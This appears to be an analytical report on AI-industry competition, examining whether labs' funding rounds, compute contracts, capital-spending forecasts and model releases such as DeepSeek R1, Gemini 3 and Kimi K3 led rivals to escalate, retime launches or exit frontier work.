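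That growth doesn't show that one lab's round caused another's. Investors were already discussing a round of up to $100 billion with OpenAI in December 2025, two months before Anthropic closed its $30 billion round. Google announced a plan to raise $80 billion for AI at about the time Anthropic filed to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but a company needs more than a few days to arrange a sum that large.

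Some of the money also appears in more than one announcement. In November 2025, Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion. Part of that money counted towards the $30 billion round in February 2026. A rival who added the two announcements together would overestimate what Anthropic had.

### Asking investors not to fund rivals

A lab can reduce its competitors' funding without convincing them of anything. Suppose Birch needs $30 billion, and only eight investors in the world can each provide $10 billion. If Alder persuades six of them not to fund its competitors, Birch can raise at most $20 billion and has to shrink its plans, even if it thinks Alder's models are poor. Birch's spending would fall after Alder's funding round, and an observer could easily mistake this for deterrence.

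Press reports said that OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion round in October 2024 not to back five other companies, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described a narrower rule, under which investors with access to the company's confidential information would lose it if they made active investments in a competitor.

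OpenAI's request to investors did not keep Anthropic short of money. Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment firm Altimeter all took part in OpenAI's October 2024 round. Microsoft and Nvidia then backed Anthropic in November 2025, and Altimeter co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. Safe Superintelligence raised about $2 billion in April 2025, with Nvidia among its backers. The request may have deterred a few investors from backing smaller start-ups, but people outside the negotiations cannot know how many.

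These overlapping investors also have little reason to want one lab to scare off another. A fund that owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic gains nothing if OpenAI's announcement makes Anthropic give up.

### OpenAI's changing total

OpenAI has given or leaked at least five separate figures for its computing plans. They cover different periods, so the last column shows each as a yearly average, counting a total "by 2030" as five years.

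| When | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (Stargate) | $500 billion | Four years | $125 billion |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | By 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, press reports | $750 billion | By 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, company presentation | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

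OpenAI's total planned spending changed much more than its yearly average. The total fell from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in February, but about half of that drop came from the shorter period it covered. By July the yearly average was almost back to its November level. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warned that the February figure covered compute while the July figure covered compute and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from the change in definition.

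The February cut offers a rough test of whether rivals took their lead from OpenAI's totals, because if they did, some should have slowed down when the total fell. None of OpenAI's main competitors announced a reduction, and in April Anthropic signed large new agreements with Google, Broadcom and Amazon. The test is weak because OpenAI closed its $122 billion round in March, which gave rivals good reason not to think it was retreating.

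In July, OpenAI raised its expected computing spending to $750 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI将云支出预期上调至7500亿美元* (2026) also listed a data-centre deal worth billions between Microsoft and the French lab Mistral, SpaceX's interest in expanding its data centres in Texas, and Anthropic's plan to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. These can't have been responses to OpenAI's figure, because they all came out in the same few days. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, described OpenAI's increase as an attempt to gain an edge in a period of intense competition for computing power. In September, OpenAI still felt badly short of computing power, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*.

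The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, not for rivals. A buyer negotiating with suppliers has a reason to look like a huge customer. The presentation also projected that OpenAI would lose $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May projection. Stan explains that spending can rise while losses fall because partners finance much of the construction. Oracle, for example, carries debt for capacity that OpenAI will use.

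### What Anthropic has to pay

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, and it hasn't published its contracts, but Anthropic had to describe its main contracts before it could sell shares to the public. The table uses the terms that Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, took from the October filing. It adds later figures from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the Broadcom lease reported by 정 (2026), in *천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나*.

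| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
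| Broadcom (leased equipment) | $161.2 billion | Not stated | Difficult, with some exceptions |
| SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Several providers of Google-designed chips | An estimated $125–150 billion | 2031 | Depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

The first three are take-or-pay contracts, although Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Together with the Broadcom lease, they come to $437 billion, just under half of the $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease obligations that Anthropic reported on November 10.

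The SpaceXAI contract commits Anthropic to far less than its headline amount. Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to finish delivery in December 2026, after which the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would probably pay for about seven months from December, or $22 billion, which is 18% of the headline amount.

The total is also spread over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion is still more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration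 Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, of which it would sell 801 million itself. That would raise $56–62.5 billion before fees, enough to cover at most ten and a half months of the payments due in the twelve months after September 2026.

A weak lab would struggle to sign such contracts, so they are a much better signal than OpenAI's totals. But the suppliers weaken the signal by providing some of the money. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March and may provide up to $20 billion more, depending on Anthropic's revenue and other conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and may add up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches computing milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover rent on its chips, at 9% interest that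 compounds instead of being payable in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion.

Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell AI models that compete with Claude. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026). A large company that owns part of a fast-growing competitor and rents machines to it has options besides racing it or giving up.

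### Did anyone spend less?

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta forecast their capital spending for the calendar year and update the forecast with their quarterly results. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the table shows what it spent in the latest quarter. All figures are in billions of dollars. The October 2026 figures come from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the rest come from the companies' results.

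| Results published | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | 75 | About 100 | 60–65 | 22.6 |
| April–May 2025 | 75 | About 100 | 64–72 | 21.4 |
| July 2025 | 85 | About 118 | 66–72 | 24.2 |
| October 2025 | 91–93 | About 125 | 70–72 | 34.9 |
| January–February 2026 (for 2026) | 175–185 | About 200 | 115–135 | 37.5 |
| October 2026 (for 2026) | Up to 205 | 220 | Up to 145 | About 170 for the year |

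None of the three companies that forecast spending by calendar year lowered its forecast in any of these updates. Microsoft's quarterly spending fell once, by $1.2 billion in the first quarter after the Stargate announcement. Microsoft attributed the drop to the timing of lease deliveries, and its spending rose above the earlier level the next quarter.

Meta's behaviour is hard to explain with the simplest contest model, in which a firm with a smaller budget than its rivals cuts back slightly when they spend more. Meta has the smallest budget of the four, yet it more than doubled its spending forecast. Its rivals' spending may have persuaded it that the prize was larger than it had thought. Meta may also have seen its own uses for the machines.

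The timing of these spending increases can't show whether the companies were reacting to each other. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all published results on October 29, 2025, so none of their increases that day could have been a reaction to the others'. Any reaction would appear a quarter later, when it would be hard to distinguish from responses to three months of news about customers and chips.

By the end of October 2026, the four companies and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, expected to spend up to $828 billion that year. SpaceX accounts for up to $88 billion of that total, leaving $740 billion for the other four. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) had put big tech's expected spending for 2026 at $745 billion. If that figure excluded SpaceX, the four companies hardly changed their plans in those three months, and the apparent increase comes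 from adding SpaceX to the total.

The companies' commitments for later years grew faster than their budgets. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Leases that haven't started account for $1.3 trillion and other purchases for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, and some of its leases run for 30 years. The totals include some spending that isn't for AI, such as consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon.

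### When investors objected

Investors became less tolerant of heavy AI spending in the last week of October 2026. On October 28, Alphabet reported revenue growth of 25%, but it had spent $51.4 billion on infrastructure in the quarter, and $9 billion more cash had left the business than had come in. Its shares fell by as much as 13%, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). Two days later, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes that fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

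The fall isn't evidence that any company planned to spend less. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that week to expect continued heavy investment. Oracle, whose cash flow had turned negative before the others', also kept building, but planned to have suppliers and customers pay more of the early costs.

When investors rewarded every spending plan, a company could gain by exaggerating. If share prices fall when plans look too big, future announcements could become more believable, because a company that still announces such a plan probably intends to carry it out.

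### The risk of spending too little

In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in September 2025, saying that Meta might waste a couple of hundred billion dollars but that being too slow was the bigger risk. Pichai spoke six months before Stargate was announced, so Stargate can't have convinced him.

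Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a more cautious approach in December 2025. A lab has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. EconoTimes reports that Amodei plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile, so he expects demand to be higher about 90% of the time.

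Buying only enough machines for the 10th-percentile scenario makes sense if an idle machine loses a lab nine times what a busy one earns. Suppose the lab earns *m* on each machine it uses and loses *c* on each idle one. Once it has bought enough for that scenario, the next machine has a 90% chance of being used and a 10% chance of standing idle, so the lab should stop there only if 0.9*m* = 0.1*c*. Pichai's remark implies instead that a missing machine costs Alphabet much more than an idle one. Both positions could be right, because Alphabet's advertising profits can cover a bad year, while the same mistake might bankrupt Anthropic.

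Anthropic could also plan cautiously because it could rent more machines at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. This was one of the two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million.

### Other reasons to spend

Demand has grown fast enough to explain much of the boom without any rivalry. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion at the start of 2026 to about $50 billion in September, according to 정. Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $30 billion when it announced its April agreement with Google and Broadcom, up from about $9 billion four months before. A monopolist facing such demand would also build, but Sequoia Capital argues in its essay that it would build more slowly,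 since it could wait to see which data-centre designs worked best.

Scarcity gives labs another reason to commit early. According to 鲍 and 张, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. When supply is short, a rival's purchase leaves less for everyone else, whether or not the rival announces it.

Shortages can also inflate the figures that labs announce. If suppliers fill 70% of every order, a lab that needs 70 machines has to order 100 to get them. Once every lab does this, suppliers can fill a smaller share of each order, and labs have to order still more. Orders grow even though no lab needs more machines. Take-or-pay terms limit this, because a lab that exaggerates might have to pay for everything it ordered.

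Capital was easy to raise for most of this period. Investors lent $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic to lease, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Broadcom backed $30 billion of this, and investors bore the risk on the other $4.5 billion. Cheap capital lets firms act on their plans, but it can't fully explain them. By November 2026, falling share prices and rising borrowing costs were making investment more expensive, but the companies kept their plans.

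**Tax rules** helped in the United States, where a law signed in July 2025 allowed companies to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. If a company buys $100 of chips, pays tax at 21% and would otherwise have spread the deduction evenly over five years, it now saves $21 in tax in the first year instead of $4.20. That is a large help to a company short of cash. But the total deduction is the same either way, and at an interest rate of 8%, getting the saving earlier is worth only about $2.90. A discount of about 3% might bring some purchases forward, but it can't explain why Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together roughly doubled their spending forecasts between October 2025 and October 2026.

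Of these explanations, demand and scarcity fit the record best because they account for both the simultaneous increases and the high price of short-term compute. They don't rule out rivalry, since Amodei worries that running short would mean losing customers to competitors, so demand and competition overlap as reasons.

### Companies that left or cut back

A few companies did cut back, including Microsoft. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had abandoned data-centre projects in the United States and Europe that would have used about 2 gigawatts of power. They thought the main reason was that Microsoft had decided not to supply more capacity for training OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that when Stargate launched, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to host OpenAI in exchange for the right to be asked first. Stargate therefore probably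 reduced Microsoft's spending, but the reason was that a customer had gone elsewhere, not that Microsoft thought it had lost a race. The analysts found that Google and Meta took over much of the abandoned capacity, so the industry as a whole hardly cut back.

The Chinese start-up 01.AI is closer to a true case of deterrence. In January 2025 it stopped training the largest models and moved the team that had trained them into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, explained that only the biggest companies could afford to keep training such models. This was weeks before the largest funding announcements, so 01.AI was deterred by its competitors' wealth, which it could have seen without any announcement. In January 2026 Apple decided to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple had fallen behind with its own assistant, Siri, and had never tried to match its competitors'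 spending on data centres, so there was little spending for an announcement to deter.

SpaceX has made the most unusual adjustment. In May 2026 it agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two companies had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. SpaceX still develops its own models and plans to spend up to $88 billion this year, but the machines it rents to Anthropic can't train xAI's models, so the deal slows one of Anthropic's competitors. SpaceX probably accepted this for the rent. Customers who are short of computing will pay a high price for it, and a lab that is behind may earn more by renting out its machines than by using them to catch up.

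## AI model releases and capability claims

Rivals can test a released model within hours, but they can only guess how much of an announced budget a lab will spend. Executives have also sometimes said publicly what a rival's release led them to do, which is better evidence of a reaction than close timing alone.

### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and anyone could try it for free. Google learned little about the technology from the release, because it had shown a similar chatbot model, LaMDA, in May 2021. But Google had let few people use LaMDA, so it hadn't known how many people wanted a chatbot. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

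The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved staff onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public on March 21. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

ChatGPT almost certainly caused this escalation. Google already had the technology but had held it back, partly because it feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage its reputation. ChatGPT raised Google's estimate of what a chatbot could be worth and threatened its search business, so staying out would have become expensive. Google probably chose the date of Bard's announcement because Microsoft was presenting a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology the next day. In its haste, Google ran an advertisement in which Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong,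 and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion on February 8.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025 came with claims that the model was nearly as good as the best American models and had cost far less to train. Outsiders could download R1 to check its ability. They could also check that it was cheap to run, since any company could rent chips and offer it to customers. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview.

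DeepSeek's training cost was much harder to check. The company put the computing cost of R1's underlying model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this with an estimated $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and notes that later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's figures.

By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). That day Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice in the days after R1 appeared. On January 29 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs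 of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation, and on January 31 OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini.

Mercer and colleagues describe o3-mini as a response to R1, but the release date is weak evidence for this. OpenAI had shown the model in December, and on January 17, three days before R1 came out, Altman had said it would launch in a couple of weeks. R1 more plausibly changed how OpenAI sold o3-mini. R1 let users read its reasoning, and in February OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning.

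R1 may also have made OpenAI more willing to release open models. On January 31, 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models and needed a different strategy. In August, OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of models that anyone could download. R1 probably prompted Altman's remark, which came soon after it, but its influence on the release is less clear because Alibaba and others also published strong open models in the six months between.

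Governments also responded to R1. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry on January 27, 2025. In April the United States began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, although officials had discussed restricting it before R1 appeared. The link to R1 is clearer for governments that named DeepSeek, which lost some customers because of the attention it drew. Australia barred its products from federal government systems on February 4, and the Czech government adopted a similar ban for state bodies in July.

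### Gemini 3 and OpenAI

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it led many public benchmarks. Within days, The Information reported that Altman had warned OpenAI staff of "temporary economic headwinds" from Google's progress. On December 1, he sent a memo declaring the company's own "code red."

According to The Information and the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told staff in the memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The memo is unusually good evidence because it lists what OpenAI gave up to respond. It also describes a change in direction but doesn't mention a larger budget, so an outsider tracking only OpenAI's total spending would probably have missed the change.

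OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3. That is far too little time to develop a model, and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that work on GPT-5.2 had taken many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Gemini 3 therefore probably didn't lead to GPT-5.2, though it did cause OpenAI to redirect staff. Altman said in December that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared and that he expected the code red to end in January.

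### The Mythos warning

The evidence is weakest for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026 after the model found serious flaws in widely used software. Rivals could read its test scores at once, but Anthropic shared details of unrepaired flaws only with people who could fix them, so competitors could not immediately check the most alarming part of the claim.

Altman called this "fear-based marketing" in an interview with the publication Core Memory. The remark doesn't show whether he believed the claim, because a company can describe a true statement as marketing. OpenAI had nothing to lose by making the remark and had a reason to make it either way, since the two companies compete for the same business customers.

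OpenAI's expansion of its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity was a more substantial act, but the programme predated the warning, and Ding doesn't claim that the warning caused the expansion. A dated internal plan could settle whether it did. The warning changed little if OpenAI had scheduled the expansion before April 7, but probably prompted it if OpenAI drew up the plan that week.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

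One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date | Event |
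|---|---|
| August 15 | Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, make a breakthrough on a related problem |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumours that somebody has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
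| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof with the program Lean and offers Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof, 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their own results |

OpenAI's reaction to the rumour is the best documented. Altman said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

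The rumour that an Anthropic model had solved Navier–Stokes was wrong, as Fortune reported. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to solve a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. OpenAI believed the rumour and responded as it would have to a true report, although Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet published anything. A lab may therefore prompt a rival to respond without announcing anything if news of its work leaks, and the rival may hear an exaggerated version.

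OpenAI also attributed its effort to a jump in its new model's abilities. It had a habit of testing unreleased models on unsolved problems, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an OpenAI paper, mentions a disproof that one of them had produced in May. OpenAI would therefore probably have tried the new model on famous problems before long, and the rumour mainly brought the attempt forward.

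The rumour led OpenAI to start the effort, but its own early results explain much of the scale. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved a question about the Euler equations, which OpenAI had included as an easier exercise. That result led OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once, and about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote were for Navier–Stokes.

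OpenAI said the cost was in the "millions of dollars". Even $10 million would be only 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on short-term computing in the same quarter. The episode shows that a lab will act on a rumour within a day if doing so is cheap. A lab would want much better evidence before it rescheduled a training run worth billions.

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had also followed a line of research it learned about from the pair's work. If so, the rumour gave OpenAI useful research information as well as a competitive signal. OpenAI replied that nobody there had seen the work before its publication, although it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also said that it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which ask for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and two for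 a counterexample. Agents that tried every version would not have needed a hint about which to try.

The race also changed how Buckmaster and Alpöge published. They had been turning an AI-written proof into a readable paper, but instead released a version that *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calls hastily published. Their announcement still came first, and OpenAI recognised their priority on the Euler result.

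### Two refutations on one day

Computer scientists use a logic problem called 3-SAT to measure how hard other problems are. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some number above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm with a bound whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation later, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists.

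Lean had checked both labs' proofs, but someone still had to confirm that each formal theorem was the one the lab had announced. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The formal theorem has a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, but it is still strong enough to refute ETH. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that AI models at Anthropic wrote the Lean proof and other copies of the same models compared it with the printed proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions of the proof, which mathematicians could follow without relying on either lab.

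Anthropic dates the core of its algorithm to October 16, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so its research can't have been a reaction to that announcement, though its publication date may well have been. Scientists give most of the credit for a result to whoever publishes it first, which can lead a lab to publish a finished result on the same day as a rival.

Suppose Alder has proved a theorem. If it publishes a rough paper today, the credit is worth 100. If it spends two weeks improving the paper, the credit is worth 110, unless a rival, Birch, publishes the same theorem first. Alder would then publish the same day and get 40. If Alder thinks there is a 5% chance that Birch will publish first, waiting is worth 106.5 on average, so it waits. A rumour that raises the chance to 30% lowers the value of waiting to 89, so Alder publishes immediately. The rumour hasn't changed Alder's research,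 but an observer would see an announcement soon after news of a rival.

Neither lab could sell the algorithm. Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The labs were competing for credit and a reputation for powerful models. A third lab could infer that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably close in this kind of research, and that both had capabilities beyond those of their public models.

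### What investors concluded

Stock market reactions can be dated and measured exactly, so researchers have studied them far more than the reactions of labs. Taboga compares share prices around the release of R1 with those around Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. The table shows the change in closing prices from the first day of each period to the last. For R1, this is a single trading day after a weekend.

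| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | No price available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | No price available | −17.1% |

The releases of R1 and Kimi K3 lowered the US market equally but hurt different companies. Taboga suggests that investors read R1 as news that good models might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models but cost much more than R1, so the news was one more strong competitor. That was worst for Chinese labs that sold similar models and had no other large business. Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, lost only about 1%.

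Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million training cost on December 27, 2024, before it alarmed investors in January 2025. Investors may have taken the figure seriously only after the app succeeded.

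Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what rivals do. After R1, investors expected labs to need fewer chips, but labs bought more. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheap models had encouraged people to use far more AI. Weekly use of models through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading US labs grew nearly fortyfold, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

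The 35% fall in Zhipu's shares over two days also did not necessarily mean that the lab had lost the race. By mid-October, researchers were already studying GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Zhipu was selling when Kimi K3 appeared.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranked listed companies by how closely their shares followed growth in the use of AI. Across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed fifth of companies gained an average of 1.7% more than the least exposed fifth from the day of a release to five trading days later. Adjusting for other known patterns in share prices reduced the difference to 0.9%, which could more easily be due to chance. The response to 36 releases by other labs was weaker.

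The gap began to open before the frontier releases, possibly because news had leaked or because labs like to launch when investors are enthusiastic. Either way, the study provides little evidence about competitors, since the large US company with the highest exposure was AppLovin, which makes software for advertising in mobile apps.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 23 releases of open models, which anyone can download, with 24 releases of closed ones. It followed prices from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Interest rates on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Shares of US technology companies did somewhat worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise for a firm conclusion.

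Overlapping windows are a serious difficulty for such studies. Björkegren studies 47 releases with a window of 31 trading days each, or about 1,460 days in total. The period from late 2022 to August 2025 had only about 700 trading days, so the average day fell within about two windows. Björkegren separates the effects of different releases by assuming that they add up, which might be wrong if a release matters less when a rival has just launched something better.

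### Choosing the day

Labs can respond to a rival much faster by bringing forward a launch than by building a new model. Taboga reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 and overtook it on a widely used index of model performance. Google also released new models. Some commentators think US labs hold back finished models so they can respond to rivals' releases, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity, so the model was less of a competitive threat than its test scores suggested.

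Labs have often announced models on the same day as a rival, or the day before. On February 15, 2024, OpenAI showed its video generator Sora a few hours after Google announced Gemini 1.5, and drew much of the attention. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at 10 a.m. and that Anthropic launched 15 minutes early.

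Labs would sometimes make announcements on the same day even if they ignored each other. Suppose two labs each make 12 major announcements a year, on days picked at random from 250 working days. They have a 45% chance of sharing at least one date. If both avoid Mondays and Fridays, which leaves 150 days, the chance is about 65%. One shared date a year is therefore no evidence of strategy. Launches minutes apart, or on the eve of a conference whose date was widely known, are much harder to explain by chance.

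A lab that wanted to spoil a rival's launch would also need to know the date. Conferences make this easy, and leaks can help. Björkegren notes that bettors on a prediction market began to expect GPT-5's release four days before it happened.

Labs also time announcements to suit their own products. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that OpenAI timed its announcement of the proof to the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had produced it. The main audience for the announcement was probably customers for the new model.

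A preview can draw attention away from a rival and costs less than a full release, because the lab doesn't yet have to serve customers. OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 but didn't sell it until December. The preview didn't drive Google out of the market. Google was also working on video and presented its own generator, Veo, in May. Taking a rival's headlines for a day can still be worthwhile for a lab seeking customers or investors.

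### Labs that stopped competing at the frontier

Smaller labs have stopped developing frontier models more often than large ones. The table lists companies that ended or cut back work on their own frontier models in 2024.

| Company | Date | Change | What happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | March | Turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to services for businesses | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff |
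| Adept | June | Stopped trying to build its own general-purpose models and concentrated on software agents | Amazon hired the founders and part of the team |
| Character.AI | August | Relied more on other companies' models | Google hired both founders |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | September | Turned from building large models to helping companies and governments use AI | They stayed |

Character.AI linked its decision most clearly to rivals' releases. It explained that it would use more outside models because many more trained models had become available since it started. Other companies had made its own training unnecessary, partly by giving models away, but it hadn't concluded that chatbots were a bad business. A free model can therefore deter rivals from training their own models while encouraging them to sell products, and a researcher who counted only the companies in the market would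 miss the deterrence.

The other companies mostly blamed money or their business models. Adept said its original plan would have required it to spend much of its attention on fundraising. Aleph Alpha's founder said a European language model was no longer enough to support a business. Rivals' releases probably contributed by raising the standard for new models, but none of these companies left within days of a particular release. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion only nine months earlier, so a lack of cash alone doesn't explain why it left.

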